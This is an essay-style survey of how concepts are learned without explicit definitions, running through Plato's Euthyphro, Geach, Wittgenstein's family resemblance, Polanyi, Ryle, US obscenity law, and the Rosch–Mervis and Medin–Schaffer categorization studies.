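# Learning concepts without explicit definitions, in philosophy and machine learning

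## What it means to have a concept without a definition

In concept learning, a person, an animal or a machine learns to sort things into those that belong to a category and those that do not. Much of it happens without definitions. People learn from examples to tell a chair from a stool, or a neighbour's face from a stranger's, and few could write down the test they apply. Programs that filter spam or read X-rays also learn from examples. Engineers supply many examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether someone who can sort things but cannot define the category understands what they are sorting. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have had a mathematical theory of when a learner can acquire such a skill from examples. How far the two discussions concern the same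 thing depends on what "concept", "definition" and "without" mean in each, and people use all three words loosely.

### Concepts, extensions and definitions

In *Scepticism of the Instrument* (1905; reprinted by HackerNoon), the novelist H. G. Wells uses the chair to show how loose a common word can be. He lists dentist's chairs, thrones, opera stalls and chairs that shade into benches or settees, then claims that, with an intelligent joiner's help, he could defeat any definition of a chair that anyone gave him. People still recognize chairs easily without such a definition.

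For the purposes of this debate, a concept is a way of sorting things into those that fall under it and those that do not. This description leaves open what kind of thing a concept is, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main options: a representation in the mind, an abstract object such as the meaning of a word, or an ability. If concepts are abilities, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Someone who holds this view has largely accepted that a good sorter has the concept, whereas someone who thinks concepts are representations can still ask what is in the sorter's mind.

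The extension of a concept is everything that falls under it. The extension of "chair" is every chair, including those nobody will look at again. A definition is a statement, short enough to take in, of conditions that all and only the instances meet. Philosophers' stock example, which Margolis and Laurence (2003) also use in *Concepts*, is that a bachelor is an unmarried man. They point out that even this definition is questionable, since the Pope is an unmarried man but hardly seems to be a bachelor.

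A definition is a statement that picks out a collection of things, called an extension, and different definitions can pick out the same extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) therefore separates three grades of adequacy. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and sense adequate if it also gives the term the right sense. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, because somebody else could have been first. "Water is H2O" is intensionally adequate, on a widely held view of such terms, but it does not give the sense of the everyday word, which people used perfectly well before there was any chemistry.

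These grades matter to anyone who learns from cases. Suppose that in one house every chair has a red cushion and nothing else does. A guest who identifies chairs by their red cushions will make no mistakes there. We could discover that the guest has the wrong idea of a chair only by asking about a new or imaginary chair without a red cushion.

### Why a definition has to be short

A definition must be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in as a whole. Without some limit on length, any concept that applies to finitely many things could be defined by listing them. A chair, for example, could be defined as anything on a list of every chair that ever was or will be, a condition that all and only chairs would meet. But nobody could write the list or read it through, and even a reader who did would learn nothing about why any item was on it.

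The requirement limits only length, so a short list can meet it. "Is one of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune" is a surveyable statement of what it takes to be a planet of the solar system, although it is only extensionally adequate, since there could have been a ninth. A short definition can also cover a large extension, as "divisible by two" covers the infinitely many even numbers.

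A subtler way to produce a trivial definition is to join whatever features the instances happen to have with "or", adding a clause for each awkward case. The result is really another list of cases. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines an opponent who insists that the things we group under one word do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their common properties. Wittgenstein replies that the opponent is "only playing with words", and that one might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

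A rule that counts features can be a definition. According to prototype theory, which psychologists developed in the 1970s, a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties that members tend to have, and it need not have any particular one of them. Margolis and Laurence present this as an alternative to definition, and it is an alternative to the classical kind, in which an instance must meet every condition on the list. But "has at least five of these seven features" is a short statement, and if all and only the instances met it, it would be a definition in the sense given above. So finding that the members of a category share no single feature does not show that the category has no definition.

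"Short enough to survey" is a vague condition. A forty-page statute on what counts as taxable income probably meets it, at least for a tax lawyer. The parameters of a large neural network clearly do not, because there are billions of these numbers, even though together they determine the network's response to any input. Whether such a network still contains something that should be called a definition is a separate dispute.

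### Recognition and tacit knowledge

Recognition means reliably telling instances of a concept from non-instances. On the classical theory, people do this by applying a definition. As Margolis and Laurence describe the theory, someone recognises a bird by breaking the concept of a bird into its components and checking whether each one applies to the animal. Learning reverses this process, with the learner assembling the components guided by experience.

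People can know a definition and still not use it to sort examples. Almost anyone can say that a grandmother is the mother of somebody's parent, but people recognize grandmothers by grey hair, wrinkles and glasses. Margolis and Laurence note that these signs wrongly include Mrs. Doubtfire, a film character played by Robin Williams, and wrongly exclude Tina Turner. They raise the case as a difficulty for the prototype theory, but it also shows that a person's ability to state a definition can differ from their ability to sort examples.

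Tacit knowledge is the usual term for knowledge that guides what people do although they cannot put it into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his starting point in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a million, usually with no idea how we do it.

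Knowing something without being able to say it seems odd for some kinds of knowledge but not for others. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares knowing how many feet high Mont Blanc is, how the word "game" is used, and how a clarinet sounds. We would be puzzled by someone who claimed to know the mountain's height but couldn't give a figure, but not by someone who knows how a clarinet sounds and can't describe it.

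### Not given, not statable, not existing

"Without a definition" can describe how a learner acquired a concept, what the learner can say about it, or the concept itself. Arguments about such concepts often switch between these meanings.

A child can learn to recognize dogs without being given a definition. A parent points to a spaniel and says "dog", does the same for a terrier and for a wolfhound in a picture book, and says no to the cat. Before long the child gets most dogs right. Philosophers call teaching by pointing "ostensive definition", a confusing name here because the parent has stated no conditions for being a dog. Dogs may still have a definition that the child wasn't taught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a zoologist's account of what a tiger is as a definition of the animal, and a zoologist might define dogs in the same way.

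In other cases the definition is short but *not statable* by the person who follows it. English speakers end "cats" with an *s* sound, "dogs" with a *z* sound and "horses" with an extra syllable. They do the same without hesitation for nouns they have never heard, giving the invented word "blick" an *s* and "brug" a *z*. Most of them could not say what governs the choice, and many have never noticed that they make one. Linguists can state the rule in a few lines. The extra syllable follows hissing and hushing sounds, such as those at the end of "horse" and "bush"; the *s* follows any other consonant made without vibrating the vocal cords; the *z* follows every other sound.

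Whether someone was given a definition of a concept doesn't determine whether they can state one. A pupil who is told that 2, 8 and 14 are right and that 3 and 9 are wrong may state the rule before any teacher has mentioned it. An adult who was taught the definition of a noun at school may have forgotten it and still be able to pick out nouns.

The plural case also suggests how those who believe that concepts in general have definitions could explain why attempts to find them have mostly failed. Margolis and Laurence report the reply that the definitions may be tacit and hard to reach by introspection. They add that people in the field generally doubt this, and that definitions are probably so hard to find because there are none. A speaker's inability to state a definition is, by itself, consistent with either explanation.

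The remaining claim is that a definition does *not exist*. The standard example is the word "game", which Wittgenstein held to cover activities linked only by overlapping resemblances. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought he could define at least what it is to play a game, and *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) gives four conditions. The player tries to bring about a specific state of affairs, such as a ball being in a hole. The player uses only means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones; a golfer, for example, may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in the hole. The player accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits also gives a shorter version, which he calls only approximately accurate, that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

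Philosophers disagree about whether Suits succeeded in defining games. In his half of *Games and the Good*, written with Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka says flatly that Wittgenstein was wrong and that Suits's analysis is persuasive. Sandis, in *Family Games*, also finds talk of "family resemblance concepts" problematic, but not for the reasons that Wittgenstein's detractors assume. He names Suits as the most famous of these detractors. Suits acknowledged that games of pure chance, including Russian roulette, "almost conform" to his definition.

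How much that "almost" matters depends on what one wants from a definition. Hurka thinks a few counterexamples would matter little if the analysis picks out something unified, interesting and close to what people mean by the word. But if a definition must cover all the instances and nothing else, a few counterexamples would refute it. Hurka's standard seems closer to the one for what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explication respects some central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. One can therefore think both that Suits produced a good explication of "game" and that the everyday word has no definition.

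If a concept has no definition, nobody can have given the learner a correct one and nobody can state one. The converse inferences are tempting but invalid. The examples of dogs and plurals show that a concept can have a definition even when the learner was never given it or the speaker can't state it.

### Four positions

On the view that definition comes first, sorting things under a concept counts as understanding, or deserves trust, only if the sorter can say what makes something an instance of it. The view goes back to Socrates, whom Plato portrays asking fellow Athenians questions such as "What is piety?"

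Others hold that anyone who can reliably tell instances of a concept from non-instances has the concept, even without a definition. People may later write a definition for some special purpose, as a lawmaker does for "vehicle", but they could already use the concept before they defined it.

A third view is based on the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which some classes of concepts can be proved learnable from examples. This means that a learner given enough random labelled examples of a concept in the class will, with high probability, find a rule that is rarely wrong on new examples from the same source.

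Finally, some say that examples never fix a concept, because any finite set of examples fits many concepts that differ on the next case. On this view, something else must determine how a learner treats new cases, perhaps the learner's own makeup or the practice of a community.

These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. The two sides disagree about whether having a concept requires a definition or only the ability to recognize instances, and no theorem about error rates will settle that. They would disagree less if everything that reliably sorts examples turned out to have an implicit definition, which is partly an empirical question about brains and trained networks.

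Supporters of Valiant's theory and those who claim that examples never fix a concept can agree that learning goes beyond its data. They disagree about how much the learner must have before the examples arrive, and whether having it amounts to having the concept already. Learning theorists start from a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules among which the learner chooses, and their guarantees hold relative to that class. A critic can accept all their theorems and still ask where the class came from. The philosopher Fiona Cowie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, observed that all induction goes beyond its data, and used this against Noam Chomsky's case that children must have inborn dispositions specific to language.

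The positions also differ over what counts as success. For a learning theorist, a learner succeeds if it makes few errors on cases drawn from the same source as the examples. By that measure, the guest who sorts by red cushions has succeeded. Someone who asks for a definition usually wants the right answer in every possible case, including a chair that arrives later with a blue cushion.

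## The view that definition comes first

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his father for murder. The father had tied up a labourer who had killed a servant, and the labourer died while the father was waiting for advice on what to do with him. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro is certain that prosecuting him is holy, so Socrates asks him what holiness is.

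Euthyphro answers that holiness is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer, even one who is a relative. Socrates replies that he asked for the single form that all holy things share, not for one or two examples of them. He wants to use that form as a model to tell whether any action, by anyone, is holy.

### Why Socrates wants a definition

Socrates gives his best reason a little later. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he points out that people who disagree about which of two numbers is greater can settle the question by arithmetic, and people who disagree about a weight can use scales. People who disagree about right and wrong have no such procedure, and they become enemies. He adds that nobody in a law court argues that wrongdoers should go unpunished. The parties agree on that general principle but still disagree about who did wrong, what he did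 and when in the case before them.

Wolfsdorf argues in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (2004) that definitions are Socrates' answer to this problem. A definition of holiness would settle Euthyphro's case as scales settle a dispute about weight. This explains why someone might demand a definition of holiness but not of a chair. People rarely disagree about chairs, and little depends on it when they do.

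Socrates also wants a definition to do more than pick out the right things. Euthyphro suggests that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so an act that pleased Zeus but was hateful to Cronus would be both holy and unholy. Euthyphro then says that the holy is what *all* the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love a holy thing because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first answer. Socrates replies that being loved by the gods is then something that happens to holy things, and that Euthyphro has still not told him what holiness is. This objection would hold even if the gods loved all holy things and nothing else. Cohen, in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, suggests that part of Plato's point is that a formula that picks out all and only the holy things may satisfy Euthyphro without being the kind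 of definition Socrates wants.

Scholars call the principle behind such passages the priority of definition. In Wolfsdorf's version it has two parts. Someone who does not know what a virtue is cannot know whether any particular thing is an instance of it, and cannot know anything ethically important about it, such as whether it can be taught. Plato illustrates the second part in the *Meno*, where Socrates asks how a person who had no idea who Meno was could know whether he was handsome or rich. For the first part, Wolfsdorf relies mainly on the *Hippias Major*. There Socrates recalls criticizing some parts of a speech as ugly and praising others as beautiful, until a questioner asked how he could know which were which if he could not say what the beautiful is, and he had no answer.

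### Geach's objection

The British philosopher Peter Geach attacked this way of thinking in a 1966 article on the *Euthyphro*, and named it the "Socratic fallacy". He charged Socrates with two assumptions:

(A) If you know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for applying it.

(B) Giving examples of the things a term applies to is therefore no use for finding out what the term means.

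Geach thought both were mistaken. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms," he wrote, and a set of examples may explain a term better than a formal definition. If people broadly agree on the examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on the criterion, they can use it to judge examples. But he thought discussion would not be useful if they agreed on neither, because they could not tell whether they meant the same thing by the word.

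Geach claimed to have met the fallacy among his contemporaries. Borges (2018), in *Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach*, quotes his two cases. In the first, a philosopher would not accept that a proper name is a word until somebody had rigorously defined "word". In the second, a person who remarks that machines are not even alive, let alone able to think, may be challenged to define "alive". Borges agrees that the second challenge is probably idle, because the everyday meaning is enough to understand the remark. He is less sure about the first. In a philosophical discussion of language, whether names count as words may depend on what the speakers mean by "word", so it is reasonable to ask first. Borges also notes that Geach never argues that demanding a definition is wrong in every context. The many things Geach says we know without definitions refute (A) as a principle about all knowledge,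 but they don't show that we know which actions are just or holy without a definition.

Geach treated (B) as a consequence of (A). Burnyeat spells out the step in *Examples in epistemology* (1977). (A) implies that without a criterion you do not know that your examples are genuine, and a definition built on examples needs some that are known to be genuine. The second premise is not part of (A), and Prior rejects it in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998). He argues that people who classify things often begin with alleged examples, work out a criterion from them, and then use it to discard the examples that were not genuine. They need to be reasonably confident that some of the examples are genuine, but they do not need to know that any particular one is.

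Suppose a naturalist starts with twelve animals that sailors call fish, one of which is a dolphin. She notices that the other eleven have gills, makes gills part of her criterion, and removes the dolphin. She did not need to know at the start which of the twelve were fish, but most of the sailors' examples had to be correct. If ten of the twelve had been dolphins and porpoises, she might have chosen warm blood as a criterion and removed the two actual fish.

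So (B) does not follow from (A). (A) implies only that nobody *knows* that an example is genuine before having a criterion. People can still learn a great deal from examples they merely believe to be genuine, provided enough of those beliefs are true.

### What counts as knowing

Prior goes further and defends (A) itself. Plato's word for knowledge, *episteme*, implies that the knower can give an account of what is known, while true belief doesn't require one. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who correctly believes which road leads to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows. But he says that true beliefs do not stay in place, like the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could walk away. A belief becomes knowledge, according to Socrates, when someone ties it down by working out the reason for it. Euthyphro's answers have the same problem, and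 he complains that whatever he and Socrates put forward moves about.

If Prior is right, someone could sort holy actions from unholy ones without mistakes and still lack knowledge in Plato's sense. Plato and Geach would then disagree more about whether to call this ability knowledge than about whether people can have it.

Prior does not think every account has to be a definition. Someone who is asked how he knows it is raining can answer that he is looking at the rain. Wolfsdorf accepts this and adds that Socrates readily claims to know ordinary things, including a poem by Simonides that he offers to discuss. On this view, ethical knowledge needs a definition because a person cannot learn to recognize courage and piety just by observing a few cases. A critic of the Socratic view can deny this, since people often seem to see that an act is cruel about as directly as they see that it is raining.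 If they do see it, they can give the same sort of account by saying that they were there and saw it.

Anyone who puts definitions first must also allow that people understand some terms adequately without defining them. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates argues that a person who does not know what knowledge is does not understand "carpentry" either, since carpentry is knowledge of how to make things in wood. Burnyeat replies that if we had to define every term in a definition before the definition could teach us anything, no analysis could begin. He thinks Plato may have partly seen this, because in the *Meno* Socrates says that a definition should use terms the other person agrees he knows.

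### Whether agreed examples can be trusted

Many of Socrates' defenders reply that he cannot have thought examples useless, because he uses them himself. In the *Laches*, the general Laches defines courage as standing one's ground in the ranks. Socrates lists other people who show courage, in illness and poverty as well as in war, and asks what is the same in all of them. Gregory Vlastos, John Beversluis and Gerasimos Santas concluded that Socrates held a weaker view than Geach supposed. On their reading, a person needs a definition only to decide difficult cases such as Euthyphro's, and can know some plain instances without one.

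Wolfsdorf disputes both the evidence and the conclusion. He counts 25 definitions in six early dialogues and finds that Socrates pursues only one, the definition of courage, by collecting examples and asking what they share. Socrates mostly uses examples to refute definitions. When Charmides says that self-control is modesty, for instance, Socrates mentions a beggar, for whom modesty is not a good thing. Burnyeat adds that the person who proposed the definition may reject the counterexample. Nicias, for example, defines courage as a kind of knowledge, and when someone objects that lions would then not be courageous, he answers that lions are merely bold.

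Wolfsdorf's other argument is more important for anyone who wants to start from plain cases. Most Greeks, he says, would have counted harming an enemy as a plain instance of justice, but in the *Republic* Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone. If Socrates is right, a person who had learned justice from generally accepted examples would have learned the wrong thing and had no reason to suspect it. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason for refusing to treat examples as decisive. It does not show that definitions are any safer, because Socrates tests a proposed definition against general assumptions, such as that courage is always a fine thing, which his companions usually accept without argument. Wolfsdorf finds no compelling reason in the dialogues to believe these assumptions, and concludes that the real force of Geach's charge remains.

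The texts are not fully consistent either. Scholars have collected 32 passages in which Socrates seems to claim some ethical knowledge. Wolfsdorf accepts only five of them as real claims, and admits that those five conflict with the priority of definition. He attributes them to Plato's dramatic purposes and notes that none of them occurs in a dialogue about a definition.

More recent readings give the principle a narrower role. Borges thinks that (A) is defensible if it applies only to moral questions, and that Socrates never held (B). Futter, in *The Socratic fallacy undone* (2019), argues that when someone fails to define a virtue, Socrates infers that the person has not yet managed to say what he knows, not that he knows nothing about it. Futter's Socrates still holds that someone who knows anything about virtue is able to put that knowledge into words. Most people are much less confident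 that they could do the same for a face or the sound of a clarinet.

### Obscenity and the law

Definitions also have practical uses that do not depend on what Plato meant by knowledge. A definition can settle a dispute between people who each trust their own judgment. It lets others check a verdict, and it lets people know in advance what will count against them. For these reasons, examiners write marking schemes and some companies write principles for their AI systems. American obscenity law shows how far a definition can meet these needs.

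In 1957, in *Roth v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech does not protect obscene material. In the following years, most of the justices accepted this rule but, like the parties in Socrates' law courts, disagreed about which cases fell under it. *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964) concerned a cinema manager near Cleveland whom an Ohio court had fined for showing *The Lovers*, a French film. Six of the nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, but no opinion had the support of more than two. Justice Potter Stewart thought that the states could punish only hard-core pornography. He wrote that he would not try to define it and perhaps never could, "but I know it when I see it", and that *The Lovers* was not hard-core pornography.

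Stewart may have been a perfectly consistent judge of pornography, but nobody else could confirm it, because the only way to find out how he would classify a film was to show it to him. Other cinema managers learned from his opinion that they could show *The Lovers*, but very little about any other film. From 1967 the whole Court worked in much the same way, overturning a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying his own test, thought the Constitution protected the material. It decided 31 cases this way.

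In *Miller v. California* (1973), five justices agreed on a definition. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
- The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
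- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test kept the rule from *Roth* that jurors must judge a work as a whole, so a prosecutor still could not rely on one lurid page of a serious novel. It also required the state to list the conduct in advance, and a work that showed none of that conduct was safe, however much it shocked a jury. Higher courts could also check a verdict against the test's conditions. A Georgia jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), every justice voted to overturn the conviction, and the Court explained that the film did not depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. Anyone who had seen the film could follow that reasoning and disagree with it, which nobody could do with Stewart's remark.

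But the conditions in the *Miller* test contain terms such as "patently offensive" and "serious", which the Court did not define. Jurors have to recognize patent offensiveness much as Stewart recognized pornography. As Burnyeat argues, definitions in general end in terms that people must already know how to apply. The test has jurors make separate judgments about parts of the question instead of a single judgment about the whole work, which makes disagreement narrower and easier to locate but does not remove it.

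Socrates would have objected instead that "what the average person here finds offensive" is the same sort of answer as "what is dear to the gods", and has the same weakness when those judging disagree. A magazine can be obscene in one county and lawful in the next, just as Euthyphro's prosecution might please Zeus and offend Cronus. The Court openly accepted this because it considered the country too large and varied for a single standard. It needed a verdict that a jury could reach, which didn't require an account of what makes a work obscene.

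Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that the new conditions would give dealers fair notice of what might bring a prosecution. Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Roth* opinion, had spent sixteen years trying to define obscenity. In a companion case decided the same day, *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, he concluded that nobody could define it clearly enough to give such notice, so the states should stop trying to suppress it among consenting adults. Stewart joined his dissent.

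## The view that recognition can stand without a definition

Justice Stewart wrote that he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people who cannot define "game" have not failed at anything, because the word has no definition to find and they use it well without one. He argued for this in sections 65 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations*, and psychologists later turned the idea into testable theories.

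### Wittgenstein's argument from games

Wittgenstein begins the argument by imagining an objector who points out that he has described small, simplified uses of language but never said what makes them all language. He admits this, but denies that they have any one thing in common that explains why we use the same word for all of them. He uses ordinary games to show how that is possible.

Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at actual games instead of assuming that they must have something in common because they share a name. Card games resemble board games in many ways, but some common features disappear and others appear. Most ball games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Patience has no competing players. Singing and dancing games entertain but lack most of the other features. The reader finds only overlapping similarities,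 like those of build, eye colour and gait among relatives, which he calls "family resemblances". Shawver illustrates this in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* with a family of four. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Elmer and Bob the same ears, and Al and Bob the same smile, but no feature occurs in all four faces.

The objector worries that nothing regulates the use of such a word. Wittgenstein replies that tennis has rules even though none limits how high a player may throw the ball. We could draw a boundary around "game" for some special purpose, but nobody has, and this has never bothered anyone who used the word. In the same way, people could measure a field in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to a region, and said that a region without clear boundaries is not a region. Wittgenstein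 answers that "Stay roughly here", said in a city square with a wave of the hand, works as an instruction.

Wittgenstein says that we would explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are called games. The listener is meant to go on and use the examples in a particular way, not to spot a common feature that the speaker knows but cannot put into words. He doesn't consider examples a poor substitute for a definition, because people can misunderstand definitions too. A little later he suggests that a person's knowledge of what a game is consists entirely of the explanations they could give. They can describe various games, show how to make up others on the same lines, and mention things they would hardly call games.

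Wittgenstein's survey of games supports the strongest of the three senses of "without a definition", that none exists. He aims his remarks about explanation at the rival view that speakers have a definition they cannot state. But the survey is fairly weak evidence. He checks features such as amusement, competition and skill, which anyone can notice by watching. Suits's definition is about how the rules make the players' task harder than it needs to be, and someone could compare chess with patience for a long time without thinking of that.

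People had used the word "game" for centuries before Suits published his definition in 1973, and had taught it to their children and corrected each other's mistakes. So people can use a concept when none of them knows a definition of it. Someone who thinks recognition is enough needs only this claim, not Wittgenstein's stronger one that games share no defining feature, which is false if Suits is right.

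McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, does not dispute that only various similarities unite games, but he thinks the idea of family resemblance is misconceived and that philosophers should drop it. One difficulty with comparing games to a family is that relatives belong to a family by birth, marriage or adoption, however little they look alike. A family therefore does have a condition of membership, and resemblance is only a sign that someone meets it.

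Wittgenstein expected the search for definitions to be least successful in ethics, where Socrates had pursued it. He compared it to drawing a sharp picture that corresponds to a blurred one. If the blurred picture shows a red rectangle, several sharp rectangles could correspond to it. But if its colours merge with no trace of an edge, a circle or a heart would correspond just as well. He advised anyone searching for such a definition to ask how we learned a word such as "good", and from what examples. A follower of Socrates could reply that learning from examples is the problem, since most Greeks learned the word "just" from examples that included harming one's enemies.

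### Polanyi and Ryle

Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell is about what people can state, and it leaves open whether there is a definition. In *The Tacit Dimension* he considers an objection to his example of recognizing a face. The police can show a witness pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the witness can put the face together from them, so perhaps the witness could tell what they knew after all. Polanyi answers that the witness knew the face before the police supplied the pictures, and that the witness cannot say how they match the nose they remember to one of the pictured noses.

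In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Michael Polanyi uses the example of cycling, for which there is a short rule. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

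The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a general argument that skill cannot always depend on statements. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He denies that acting intelligently always means considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A doctor, for instance, may think of a rule that doesn't suit the patient. If every intelligent act had to follow an intelligent act of considering a rule, the doctor would first have to consider which rule to consider, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. So some intelligent acts must come from an ability that does not involve consulting rules.

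Ryle also describes a boy who picks up chess without hearing or reading the rules. He watches other people's moves and notices which of his own they accept and which they reject. For Ryle, the boy knows how to play, even if he cannot say how a knight moves. Ryle's use of "knows" is an alternative to Plato's, which requires the knower to give an account.

Ryle's argument shows only that people do not have to think of a rule each time. English speakers add the right plural ending to a noun without considering the rule that linguists have found, but the argument does not rule out that their brains apply it. Chess has rules even if the boy in Ryle's example never learns to state them. Ryle gives a reason to count reliable sorting as knowledge, but no reason to think that the things sorted lack a definition.

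### Family resemblance in the laboratory

Wittgenstein told his readers to look and see whether games have anything in common. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for shared attributes among furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose 20 members of each category, ranging from good examples to poor ones. For furniture, chairs were a good example and telephones a poor one. Each of 400 students received six words, one from each category, and had 90 seconds per word to list the item's attributes. Two judges then removed attributes that were clearly false. They also added an attribute to an item if it was clearly true of that item but students had listed it only for other members of the category.

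Four of the categories had one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and two had none. Even an attribute that all members share might not separate the category from other things. People eat every kind of fruit, for example, but they eat many other things too.

Rosch and Mervis then measured how much each item had in common with the rest of its category. They gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of members that had it, so an attribute that applied to 15 kinds of furniture counted 15. An item's score was the total weight of its attributes. Other students had already rated each item's typicality, meaning how well it fitted their idea of the category. Items with higher scores were generally rated more typical. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

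This may also explain why people feel sure there must be a common feature. When Rosch and Mervis told students about the results, they generally insisted that the members of each category shared many attributes, although they could not name one without a counterexample. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes. The five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) shared two. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks only of cars and buses will find plenty of common features.

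For narrower categories, the students found many more attributes that all the members shared. These categories were cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, which the students described from pictures. Chairs may therefore be easier to define than furniture, although the judges who chose the pictures had left out anything that was not clearly a chair. The more typical pictures still had more in common with the others. The lists also record only what came to mind in ninety seconds. A student describing "golf" would probably mention balls and clubs but leave out that the rules forbid the easiest way of getting the ball into the hole.

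Rosch and Mervis could show only that resemblance and typicality go together in natural categories. To test whether resemblance has an effect of its own, they made up categories of letter strings. Thirty students learned to tell one set of six strings from another. One set was JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, though the students saw each string's letters in a scrambled order. No letter appears in all six strings. The students practised until they could sort every string correctly. In sets built this way, they averaged 2.8 errors on the two middle strings, which share the most letters with the others, and 5.5 on the two end strings. After further practice, they still responded faster to the middle strings, taking 560 milliseconds rather than 692.

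So people can learn to recognize the members of a category that have no feature in common, but such a category can still have a definition. Every string in the set above contains an M or a Q, and no string in the set that Rosch and Mervis paired with it contains either letter. A student who noticed this could have sorted the strings perfectly by checking for those two letters. That rule would not explain all the results, because students were faster on the middle two strings than on the two next to them, although all four contain both letters.

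### Sorting by prototypes and by remembered cases

Rosch and Mervis described how categories are organized but left open how people mentally sort things into them. According to prototype models, people who see enough members of a category form a prototype, a summary of what its members are like, and compare new things with it. Two findings seemed to support this. After people have learned to sort a set of patterns, they classify the central pattern of each category almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on, even if they have never seen it. Several days later, they have forgotten more about the training patterns than about the central ones.

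Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that people could produce both results without storing any summary. In their theory, an early exemplar model, a learner remembers individual cases, and a new item brings similar cases to mind. Each feature on which two items differ gets a number between 0 and 1, near 0 if the difference matters a great deal and 1 if it does not matter at all. The similarity of the two items is the product of these numbers. The probability that the learner will put a new item in a category is its total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to all the remembered cases.

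Suppose a learner has seen five cards, three of which belong to a category. The members are a small red circle, a large red triangle and a large blue circle. They have no feature in common, since one is blue, one is a triangle and one is small. The learner now sees a large red circle for the first time. If every difference counts as 0.2, the similarities are:

| Remembered card | Member? | Differs from the new card in | Similarity |
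|---|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | Yes | size | 0.2 |
| Large red triangle | Yes | shape | 0.2 |
| Large blue circle | Yes | colour | 0.2 |
| Large blue triangle | No | colour, shape | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Small blue triangle | No | size, colour, shape | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 |

The similarities to members add up to 0.6 and those to all five cards add up to 0.648, so the learner will accept the new card with a probability of 0.6/0.648, or about 93 per cent. The same calculation gives 96 per cent for the small red circle, which the learner has seen before. The large red circle is the prototype, since most of the members are large, most are red and most are circles. The learner classifies it almost as well as a familiar card without having stored a prototype.

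The example also reproduces the effect of forgetting. If the learner forgets the small red circle, the probability of accepting that card falls from 96 to 63 per cent, because most of its support came from the memory of the card itself. The probability for the large red circle falls only from 93 to 89 per cent, because the learner still remembers two other members that support it. The rule "at least two of large, red and round" would also sort these five cards. Whether a similarity score is itself a rule of this kind is a further question.

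Medin and Schaffer tested their theory against prototype models and other models that add up the evidence from separate features. Suppose one item differs from one remembered member of a category in one feature and from another member in three, while a second item differs from both members in two. Each item has four differences in total, so a theory that only counts differences treats them alike. Medin and Schaffer's theory multiplies the values of the differences from each member, then adds the results. If each difference counts as 0.2, the first item scores 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 and the second scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The first item scores higher for any value between 0 and 1, so the theory predicts that a close match to one remembered member helps more than a moderate match to two. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, the theory consistently fitted people's judgments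 better than the additive models did.

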